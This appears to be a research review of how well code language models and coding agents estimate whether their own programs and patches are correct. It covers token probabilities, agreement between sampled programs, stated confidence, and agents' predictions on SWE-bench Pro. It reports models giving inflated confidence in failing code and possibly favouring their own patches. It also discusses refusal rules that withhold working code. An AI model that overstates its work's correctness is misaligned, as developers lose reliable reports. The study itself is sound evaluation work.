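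On BigCodeBench, two models were more confident in programs that failed than in programs that passed. CodeLlama's mean confidence was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder's was 0.920 and 0.897. However, Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate fell from 66% on MBPP+ to 8% on BigCodeBench, while DeepSeek-Coder, which did equally well on MBPP+, passed 21%. A drop as steep as Qwen2.5-Coder's may have a systematic cause, such as answers in the wrong format. If so, its high confidence in those failures is weak evidence of how confident it is when it makes ordinary mistakes.

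#### The least confident tokens

A mean over the whole program could hide the one low-probability token that matters, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also averaged only the lowest 10% of token probabilities. On HumanEval+, this widened the gap between passing and failing programs. CodeLlama's average was 0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones, and all four models separated the two groups a little more clearly than with the full mean. On MBPP+, three of the four models separated them less clearly. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder again had higher averages for failing programs than for passing ones, by more than 0.1.

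A likely reason for the mixed results is that the lowest probabilities often occur where the model had several good options. When a model names a variable or chooses between a loop and a built-in function, each option gets a modest probability even though all of them would work. A common misunderstanding of the task, however, can produce a bug in which every token has a high probability.

#### Keeping only the most confident programs

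Confidence is useful to a developer if the most confident programs pass more often than the rest. On MBPP+, CodeLlama passed 46% of all tasks and 66% of the tenth it was most confident about. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 66% of all tasks and 80% of its most confident quarter. OpenCoder had the highest overall pass rate of the four models (71%), but it passed 71% of its most confident tenth and only 67% of its most confident quarter.

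The worst result was on BigCodeBench, where none of the 114 most confident programs from CodeLlama passed, and none of the 114 from Qwen2.5-Coder did either. Even among the 285 programs in CodeLlama's most confident quarter, none passed, although about 18 would be expected at its overall pass rate of 6.5%. A tool that accepted only confident code would have done worse here than one that picked programs at random. Choosing programs by entropy gave broadly similar results.

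Even smaller models gave similar results. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) measured the average entropy of next-token predictions for three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Its correlation with passing was between −0.22 and −0.42, so programs with higher entropy failed more often, but the relationship was weak.

### Agreement between sampled programs

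Two programs with different text get separate token probabilities, even if they do the same thing. One way around this is to ask the model for several programs, run them on the same inputs, and check whether their outputs match. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

A task might ask for a function that rounds a number to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero. A model writes ten programs, and we run each on 2.5 and −2.5.

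| Number of programs | Output for 2.5 | Output for −2.5 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | −3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | No |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | No |

The six correct programs may look quite different from each other, but they form one group because their outputs match. The next three call Python's `round`, which sends halves to the nearest even number. The last one adds 0.5 and cuts off the fraction, which goes wrong for negative numbers. The entropy over the groups, often called semantic entropy, is

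entropy = −sum over groups of (share × ln share)

The entropy here is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten programs behaved differently, and zero if they all behaved the same.

If all ten programs called `round`, they would form a single group and the entropy would be zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct. The method measures how consistent the model is, so it can't detect an error that all the programs share. The entropy also depends on the choice of inputs. If we had run the original ten programs on 2.3 and 7.8, all of them would have returned 2 and 8, and the entropy would have been zero even though four of the programs are faulty.

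Entropy is also a score for the whole task, so all ten programs get the same 0.90. To choose between them, one can score each program by its group's share of the ten, which is 0.6 for the six correct programs and 0.3 or 0.1 for the others. Although these shares lie between 0 and 1, programs with a share of 0.6 won't necessarily pass 60% of the time.

Two studies use similar names for a different quantity, the share of sampled programs that pass the tests. The security study calls it "sampling-based consistency" and reports an ECE of almost zero. Rakasi and colleagues call it P(True) and report correlations with passing of up to 0.84. Computing this share requires running the tests, so it can't predict their results beforehand.

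#### Comparing the code without running it

HonestCoder, an early system described in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), measured agreement between programs without running them. A model wrote 20 programs for each task, and HonestCoder compared every pair by their text, their syntax, the way data moves between their variables, and their embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a piece of code). The confidence was a weighted average of these similarities. If it was too low, HonestCoder showed the developer a refusal instead of code.

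Li and colleagues tested the system on 2,265 Python and Java tasks with four models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They report an AUROC 27.79% higher than that of the best earlier method, a relative gain that would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to about 0.77. Prediction was easier than it sounds, because a task counted as passed if any of its 20 programs passed. The score therefore predicted whether the model could solve the task at all, and a developer who saw only one of the programs could get a wrong one even when the score correctly predicted a pass.

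Similar code can also behave differently. Two programs that differ only in `<` and `<=` would get a very high similarity score, while a loop and a built-in function that give the same results could get a low one.

#### Grouping programs by what they do

Sharma and David grouped programs by behaviour, adapting a method Kuhn and colleagues developed for written answers. They had GPT-3.5 write five programs for each of the 831 programming competition problems in LiveCodeBench, and had CodeGen do the same for only the 239 easy ones. To compare two programs, they used symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols in place of actual inputs and searches for an input on which the two behave differently. If the search found none within ten seconds, they treated the programs as equivalent.

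For GPT-3.5 on the easy problems, the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed was −0.56, which Sharma and David call "strong" in one place and "weak" in another. Entropy therefore accounted for nearly a third of the variation in test results (r² of about 0.31). For CodeGen the correlation was −0.24. The program's probability was less closely correlated with test results, at 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for CodeGen. Kuhn's original method, which groups answers by whether their text seems to mean the same thing, had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.04 for GPT-3.5).

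Sharma and David also tried ignoring token probabilities and weighting all five programs equally. The correlations were −0.51 for GPT-3.5 and −0.31 for CodeGen, close to those of the full method. Most of the information seems to come from whether the programs agree, and token probabilities can even obscure disagreement. In the passenger example, CodeGen's three wrong programs all behaved differently, but one of them had 99.95% of the combined probability. The standard entropy formula gives about 0.005, as if the programs nearly all agreed, while equal weights give 1.10. The paper reports 7.4 for this example because its printed formula omits the weights in front of the logarithms.

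Sharma and David then used the entropy to decide when to withhold a program. They counted a program as correct if it passed at least 90% of its tests, and removed some of the incorrect programs so that these wouldn't dominate. A threshold on entropy gave the right decision 81.2% of the time, or 77.8% with equal weights. A threshold on the program's probability gave the right decision only 36.5% of the time, which is worse than always giving the more common answer.

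The reported share of wrong programs accepted is 0.01%. With 831 problems, the smallest possible share above zero is about 0.12%, so the true figure is probably 0.01, or 1%, which would still be low. The tradeoff was that the rule often withheld programs that worked, and these wrong refusals made up 17.5% of all decisions.

### Results with larger and newer models

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models, again with LiveCodeBench. The seven open models ranged from Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B to gpt-oss-120B and a version of Qwen3-Coder that the paper lists at 485 billion parameters. Each model wrote 12 programs per problem. Another model generated test inputs, and programs that produced the same outputs on every input formed a group.

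| Model | Correlation of token-level entropy with correctness | Correlation of semantic entropy with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | −0.09 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.11 | −0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.43 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | −0.42 | −0.63 |

Correctness is the average share of hidden tests that the 12 programs passed. Agreement tracked correctness fairly well for every model. Token-level entropy was nearly useless as a predictor for the smaller models, and for three of them it was higher on problems where the programs passed more tests. It was more informative for the two largest models. Token probabilities may become more useful as models grow, but two models are too few to tell.

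Counting the programs equally again worked as well as weighting them by probability. How the programs were grouped mattered far more. Running them gave the best results in every comparison, while symbolic execution, the method Sharma and David had used, was much weaker. Wei and colleagues explain that symbolic execution can spend time on inputs that the problem rules out, such as lists of negative length. On complicated programs it often ran out of time, and the two programs being compared then counted as equivalent.

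These correlations are across problems. They show that a model's answers agree with each other more on problems it can solve, which helps in deciding whether to use its answer or pass the problem to a stronger model. They don't show how well agreement can be used to pick a working program when only some of the 12 work.

#### How often samples share a bug

Wei and colleagues also measured how often a model repeats the same mistake across its programs. They had GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each write six programs for every easy LiveCodeBench problem, then looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. Five or six programs were wrong in the same way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. On such problems the entropy is close to zero, and the agreement wrongly suggests that the code is correct.

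Different models tend to make different mistakes. The share fell to 6% when Wei and colleagues took three programs from each model instead. Combining programs from two models also strengthened the correlation with correctness, from −0.67 to −0.74 for Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B, and from −0.60 to −0.71 for gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Combining the two largest models brought little or no improvement.

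The benefit is clearer in decisions about single answers. Wei and colleagues chose one program from the largest group and set the threshold to accept 5% of wrong answers. The rule accepted 40% of correct answers when all the programs came from Qwen3-8B, and 72% when GLM4-9B was added. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, adding a second model raised the share of correct answers accepted from 18% to 49%. Part of the gain may come from the second model changing which program the rule selects.

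#### Weaker results from repeated sampling

The several-program scores in Rathnasuriya and Yang's comparison performed much worse. Scores based on the similarity of the programs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. The best score that combined probabilities across samples reached 0.70 for DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+, but only 0.57 for Qwen2.5-Coder. None of these scores groups programs by their outputs, which may explain much of the difference from Wei and colleagues' results. The benchmarks also differ. LiveCodeBench mixes easy problems with very hard ones, which makes any score that detects hard problems look better.

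In a separate test, Rathnasuriya and Yang had each model write 50 programs for every MBPP+ task. CodeLlama produced no passing program for about 90 of the 378 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder for about 57, and the other two models for 45 to 50 each. Each model solved most tasks either nearly every time or never. For the tasks it never solved, no method of choosing between samples could have found a working program. A useful score for these tasks would show the developer when to stop trying, and agreement between samples can do that only if the wrong programs differ from each other.

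#### What nobody in these studies measured

None of these studies measured token probabilities or agreement for a leading closed model of 2025 or 2026. Rathnasuriya and Yang say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger proprietary models. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't always get token probabilities. Sharma and David used GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's newer models didn't return the log-probabilities they needed. The security study couldn't get token probabilities for Qwen3-Coder-Next, even though its weights are public, because the company hosting the model didn't provide them.

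Agreement doesn't have this problem, since the version with equal weights needs only the programs and a safe place to run them. However, it requires extra generation, which was 12 programs per answer in Wei and colleagues' tests.

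## Can a model judge its own code when asked?

A model produces token probabilities while it is still writing a program. Asking it about the finished program lets it use all of the code, so it may detect a mistake it missed while writing. But a model that misinterpreted the task when writing the code may misinterpret it the same way when checking, and judge the incorrect program to be correct.

### Ways of asking

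Researchers have asked in four main ways. The prompts here are simplified examples, and the first two follow the task and the finished program.

| Method | Sample prompt | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | "How likely is this function to pass its tests? Reply with a number from 0 to 1." | The number |
| True or False | "Is the proposed function correct? (A) True (B) False" | The probability of "(A)" |
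| Pairwise | "Here are two tasks. Which are you more confident of solving?" | A rating built from many such choices |
| Option to decline | "Write this function only if you are more than 95% sure of it. Otherwise reply 'I don't know'." | Code or a refusal |

Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but the reply may not contain one. When it didn't, Spiess and colleagues tried again up to three times and then recorded 0.5. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of Python, Java and SQL problems, has the model choose from six levels, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%). Fixed levels are easy to read but coarse. If the levels are evenly spaced, a model whose programs pass 70% of the time has to choose between 60% and 80%.

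The True or False method needs access to token probabilities, but it gives a finer scale. Normalising the probability of "True" either raises it or leaves it unchanged.

Pairwise answers need a further step to become scores. One option is the Elo system from chess, which treats each task as a player that wins when the model is more confident about it. After each comparison,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

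where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, K sets the size of the change, and the expected result depends on the difference between the two ratings. If two tasks both start at 1,000 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. Comparing every pair of HumanEval's 164 tasks would take 13,366 prompts. The ratings can only show discrimination, because the top-rated task might still have just a 30% chance of success.

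### The first tests on code

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried P(True) on HumanEval, using four language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They had not trained these models specifically on code, though code made up about 10% of the general training data.

Without example answers marked right or wrong, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, on code and on other tasks, though it could still separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding up to 20 such examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. The examples came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned from them roughly how often such answers are right. That would correct its average confidence without helping it tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

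Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own attempts before asking whether one of them was correct. This helped a lot with short answers but less with programs. A model can easily see which trivia answer is most common, but to compare programs it has to work out which ones do the same thing.

When the models judged each other's answers, larger models did better, and smaller models' answers were easier for all of them to judge. A model that judges a weaker model's code well may therefore be worse at judging its own.

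Kadavath and colleagues used a different method from P(True) on their second code dataset, which had 2,000 test functions from GitHub. They added an output to their largest model and trained it to predict, from the task alone, whether most of the model's attempts would pass. When they trained it only on trivia questions, the AUROC on these functions was 0.69. It rose to 0.88 when the training also included Python functions and other tasks. This shows that a model can learn which coding tasks it is likely to solve, which is different from finding the fault in a finished program.

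### A number or True/False

Spiess and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 about the same code whose token probabilities they had measured. GPT-3.5 had these results on the four tasks with tests, before any rescaling:

| Task | Stated number: ECE | Skill | AUROC | Normalised True/False: ECE | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in lines (DyPyBench) | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.53 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.53 |
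| Functions (HumanEval) | 0.22 | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.19 | +0.01 | 0.74 |
| Functions (MBPP) | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| Repair (Defects4J) | 0.60 | −2.72 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for judging whether a program worked. Its average was between 0.75 and 0.89 on all four tasks, so, like the mean token probability, it hardly varied with difficulty. It also barely helped rank working programs above failing ones. The ranking score of 0.43 on repair looks worse than guessing, but with only 120 bugs the standard error is about 0.07, so the difference may be due to chance.

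The True or False method separated working functions from broken ones much better than the stated number did, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. Part of the difference may be due to noise, because Spiess and colleagues sampled the stated number at temperature 1.0 and used the first usable reply, but read the True or False probabilities directly. The True or False method's skill score on HumanEval was still only 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero with 164 problems. GPT-3.5's probabilities ranked its functions fairly well but were on the wrong scale, and a fitted rescaling raised the skill score to 0.14. The same rescaling raised the stated number's skill score only from −0.24 to −0.05, still slightly worse than always predicting the base rate.

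Normalising changed the scale of the confidence scores but barely changed their ranking. On HumanEval, the raw scores had an AUROC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.37, which was twice the normalised ECE. On repair, the raw scores had the better ECE, at 0.04 against 0.24. Raw scores are lower, so they are closer to the success rate on a task where most programs fail. The low ECE is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 recognised how hard the repairs were, and Spiess and colleagues found no good calibration on repair in the reliability diagrams.

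It's also unclear whether asking the model about its code was worth the extra prompt. The product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on HumanEval and 0.70 on MBPP, about as good as the True or False prompt. On single lines, the product was clearly better, with 0.67 against 0.53 for the prompt. Asking may do worse there because whether a line works often depends on code elsewhere in the project, which the model can't see when it reviews the line.

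The other two models were worse at judging their functions. Codex's normalised True or False score had an AUROC of 0.61 on HumanEval. CodeGen2, which had no training in following instructions, had an AUROC of 0.34, so its scores tended to be higher for programs that failed than for programs that worked.

Adding five random examples with verdicts raised GPT-3.5's skill score from 0.01 to 0.12 on HumanEval and from −0.11 to −0.03 on MBPP. On single lines of code, random examples lowered the score, but examples retrieved for their similarity to the new line raised it.

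### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer models can also be badly overconfident. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* asked three of them, in a separate request after each program, for a number from 0 to 1 and a written reason. These are the results for functional tests alone, with programs sampled at a temperature of 0.4:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Failed with confidence of at least 0.8 (share of all programs) |
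|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.54 | 62.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.43 | 0.43 | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.77 | 0.72 | 82.2% |

Results at the other five temperatures were similar. In almost every case, the average confidence exceeded the pass rate by an amount equal to the ECE, so nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence.

Gemini's three figures are almost equal. This would happen if it gave every program a confidence of 1, in which case all three would equal its failure rate. It would also happen if Gemini gave 0 to some of the failing programs and 1 to everything else, and those scores would be useful to a developer. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell how well any of these models ranked their programs.

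The pass rates behind these results are surprisingly low for a recent coding model like Qwen3-Coder-Next writing short, self-contained Python programs. At most 18% of its programs can have passed, since 82.2% failed even though the model was highly confident in them. The tests ran without a network connection and with limits on memory and time. This setup may have caused some failures that a model could not predict from reading its code, so some of the measured overconfidence may come from the tests. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are far behind the strongest models of 2026, so their ECEs are a poor guide to how well calibrated those newer models would be.

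### A language model as judge

Rathnasuriya and Yang included two scores from a language model that reads a task and a program and estimates, without running the code, whether the program will pass. The two scores were almost identical, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.63 across the four models and two benchmarks. Six of the eight values for the main score were below 0.55, too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing on benchmarks of this size. Coding agents that can run code and review patches are a separate case.

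A basic token-probability score ranked the programs better than the judge did in seven of the eight cases. The exception was OpenCoder on MBPP+, where the judge scored 0.63 and token probabilities scored 0.52. Rathnasuriya and Yang describe the judge as an external model, so these results may not show how well the four models would judge their own code. They do show that a language model's judgment isn't always better than the token probabilities already available.

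### Permission to say "I don't know"

A model could also use its confidence to decide whether to answer. Rathnasuriya and Yang told models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The prompt set a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining.

The penalty for a wrong program determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct program earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining earns nothing. If a program has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c), so a penalty of 19 points corresponds to a threshold of 95%. OpenCoder passes 71% of MBPP+ tasks, so if that average were the only information available, it should decline every task at this penalty.

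Rathnasuriya and Yang illustrate the result with one MBPP task, which asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder wrote a function that checks for a sum of two squares instead of declining the task. That function gives the wrong answer for numbers such as 3, which is 4 − 1 but not a sum of two squares.

The other models reportedly show the same pattern, but no refusal rates are given. The example shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it has permission to decline, but not how often this happens or whether models decline more often on tasks they would fail. It also doesn't show whether OpenCoder answered because it was confident in its program or because it ignored the instruction. Asking for a stated confidence alongside the code would help distinguish these explanations.

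### Are weak models the most overconfident?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is a claim from psychology that people with little skill overestimate their ability the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) argues that code models do the same. The study covers 37 programming languages and six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Phi-3. Most of it uses multiple-choice questions, such as which types of variable start with a dollar sign in Perl. These test what a model knows about a language rather than whether it can judge a program it has written.

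The paper defines the effect in terms of

overconfidence = perceived performance − actual performance

Actual performance is the share of questions a model gets right. Perceived performance is either its average stated confidence or its average rating from pairwise choices, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The paper's charts show larger gaps between the two for weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, and for languages in which models do badly, such as COBOL and Prolog.

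A model whose confidence doesn't vary with difficulty would produce this pattern. If its confidence is always 0.8, it is overconfident by 0.3 in a language where it gets 50% right and underconfident by 0.1 where it gets 90% right. Such a model is still miscalibrated, which matters to a developer working in COBOL. But confidence only has to change less than accuracy to produce the pattern, so the pattern need not mean that weak models are especially bad at judging their own code. GPT-3.5's stated confidence behaved in much the same way on Spiess and colleagues' tasks.

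#### Regression to the mean

Chance can also create this pattern. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, with a true accuracy and a confidence of 0.7 in all 37 languages, and each language has 25 questions. Its measured accuracy will still be about 0.5 in its worst language and 0.9 in its best, so it will seem overconfident by 0.2 in the worst and underconfident by 0.2 in the best. On a new set of questions, both results would move back towards 0.7, an effect called regression to the mean.

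Researchers could check for this by using half of the questions to rank the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence. The paper acknowledges that the effect might be purely statistical and leaves the matter open. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because models are likely to know less about COBOL than about Python.

The pairwise ratings have another problem. In Elo, the winner usually gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays the same however confident the model is. If the study rescaled each model's ratings separately, the average would tend to land near the middle of the range for weak and strong models alike, making weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident. The paper reports that pairwise confidence crosses actual performance as models improve, and suggests that the best models may be underconfident, but such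 rescaling alone could cause this pattern.

#### What the correlations measure

The paper's main correlations compare actual performance with stated confidence minus pairwise confidence, which is not the quantity the paper defines. The rank correlation across the 37 languages is 0.775. If this difference in confidence measured overconfidence, the positive correlation would mean that models overestimate themselves most where they do best, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect. That interpretation appears in one passage of the paper, but the abstract states the reverse.

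In fact, the difference can't measure overconfidence, because it leaves out actual performance. Take two invented languages:

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Pairwise confidence | Stated − accuracy | Stated − pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Language B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 |

As claimed, overconfidence falls from 0.3 to 0 as accuracy rises, but the difference in the last column increases. That difference would also increase, from −0.10 to 0.35, if stated confidence matched accuracy in both languages. A positive correlation can therefore appear whether or not overconfidence falls as accuracy rises.

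The correlations reported for models are identical to those for languages in every digit, including a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. A rank correlation across six models can't have a p-value that small, since even a perfect match between two rankings of six has a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. The p-value does fit 37 languages, so the paper probably printed the language results twice.

Popularity rankings of programming languages could provide a better test, because they don't depend on luck in the models' answers. The paper reports a correlation of 0.797 between a language's rarity on GitHub and perceived performance, and presents this as evidence that models are more overconfident in rare languages. But perceived performance measures only confidence, so without accuracy, the correlation can't show whether that confidence was too high.

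For code generation, the study used eight languages from the MultiPL-E benchmark and the same difference between stated and pairwise confidence. The rank correlation was 0.734, nearly the same as the multiple-choice result of 0.775, though the paper describes it as much weaker. With only eight languages, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.95, so the result can't show whether the relationship is weaker for written code. Like the other results, this one is also flawed because it doesn't compare a model's confidence with how often its programs worked.

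## Can coding agents predict whether they will solve a task?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. Fixing a bug in a real project can take dozens of steps, so a prediction made at the start has to account for whether the agent will find the right files, diagnose the fault and write a patch that breaks nothing else.

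*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes two complications that a single confidence value doesn't account for. Uncertainty builds up over successive decisions, and the agent's actions determine what it sees later. An agent that opens the wrong file early may never see the evidence against its diagnosis.

Well-calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the whole run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per task, gives each step a confidence of 0.95, and gets 95% of all its steps right, so its step-level confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that a single error ruins a run. About 60% of runs succeed if errors are independent, but 95% succeed if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs.

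### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define a probability for the whole run, which they call P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information available)

The information depends on when someone asks.

| Time of the prediction | Information available |
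|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description and the project's code |
| During the work | The record of the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps |
| After the work | The task description and the finished patch, already applied to the project |

Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent make each prediction, using the same model as the agent that does the work. The predicting agent could read and search the project, but it had read-only access so that it couldn't see test results. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about an agent that writes and runs its own tests before judging a patch.

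Three models attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean prediction before | Mean prediction after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
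| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All three models were badly overconfident before and after attempting the tasks. Their Brier scores afterward imply skill scores of about −0.8 for GPT and Claude and −2.8 for Gemini, so always predicting each model's own success rate would have scored far better. Gemini's predictions beforehand averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between easier and harder tasks.

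The predictions also ranked solved tasks above failed ones poorly. Predictions made before the work had slightly higher AUROCs than those made after it, even though the later assessor had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues find this suggestive because it holds for all three models, but they note that no single difference is statistically significant. The agreement is weak evidence, because if the two predictions were equally good, the earlier one would score higher for all three models one time in eight by chance. It would happen more often if the models' results are correlated, as they may be because the models attempted the same tasks.

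Their explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. After seeing a tidy patch, the assessor raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

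Combining the two predictions involved a trade-off between calibration and discrimination. Taking the higher of the two gave the best AUROCs for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65) but raised their overconfidence to 44 and 46 percentage points. Taking the lower one cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC at 0.57.

### Falling confidence during the work

A warning halfway through a failing run would save money, because the developer could stop the run or step in. The agents' confidence fell as they worked.

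| Model | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | After the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, but only because its average confidence moved closer to its success rate. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both checkpoints. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52. However, Gemini had only 22 successes and Claude 27, so each of these values has a standard error of about 0.07.

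Larger drops in Claude's confidence were weakly associated with success. Its confidence fell by 0.46 on average in runs that succeeded and by 0.38 in runs that failed, so a tool that stopped runs after a large drop would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

Claude's average rose from 17% to 61% once the assessor saw a finished patch. The assessor may have been reacting only to the work being incomplete, which is also true partway through runs that go on to succeed. The prompt used during the run also asked about signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

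Run length doesn't reliably predict failure either. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of how coding agents behave, found that longer runs can indicate failure or success, depending on whether the analysis controls for the agent or for the difficulty of the task.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for assessing a patch after the agent had finished. They told the assessor to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability that the patch was correct. In one task, for the book catalogue Open Library, the agent added a new identifier to a list of fields to fetch, but its patch failed. An assessor asked whether the patch was correct gave it 85%. The one told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

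This prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

A lower ECE could mean that the model is better at distinguishing working patches from failing ones, or only that it is less confident about all of them. When most patches fail, subtracting 0.15 from every prediction brings the average closer to the success rate without improving that distinction. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence on patches that passed and on patches that failed. A larger drop on failing patches means the prompt added some information about which patches work, while equal drops mean it only lowered confidence overall.

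| Model | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's confidence fell about as much on passing patches as on failing ones. Gemini's and Claude's fell more on failing patches, which is what a developer would want, but neither difference is statistically significant. The Open Library case shows that looking for bugs can uncover a real one, but not that it does so often enough to matter.

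A simple formula could also make GPT's shift with less computation. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw confidence to success rate, lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But the curve leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.58. With so little information in the ranking, most of the rescaled predictions must lie close to 35%, and a developer would learn little more from them than from the average success rate. The ECE of 0.01 is also suspiciously low, because on 100 new tasks even a constant prediction equal to the true success rate would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. The curve was probably fitted and tested on the same tasks.

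### Do models favour their own patches?

Each model assessed patches from its own family, so the overconfidence might come from a preference for familiar work. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks.

| Judge | Mean prediction for GPT's patches | Mean prediction for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

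The paper describes the first row as self-preference by GPT and the second as the opposite. A simpler explanation is that GPT's patches were better, since both judges rated them about 20 points higher than Gemini's and GPT solved more tasks on the full set. Both judges were also badly miscalibrated on the other model's patches, with ECEs of 0.44 and 0.56. Self-preference therefore can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, although 25 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

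### How much could broken tests explain?

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so some of the recorded failures may be correct patches, and the models may be less overconfident than they look.

If exactly 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and every patch that passed was correct, the true success rates could be at most 30 points higher than the recorded ones. They would be that much higher if each model wrote a correct patch for all 30 broken tasks and the tests rejected every one. The last column below also assumes that the tests reject every patch for the broken tasks, but that the models solve those tasks only as often as the other 70.

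| Model | Mean prediction after | Recorded success | All 30 broken tasks hid a correct patch | Broken tasks solved as often as the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 39% |

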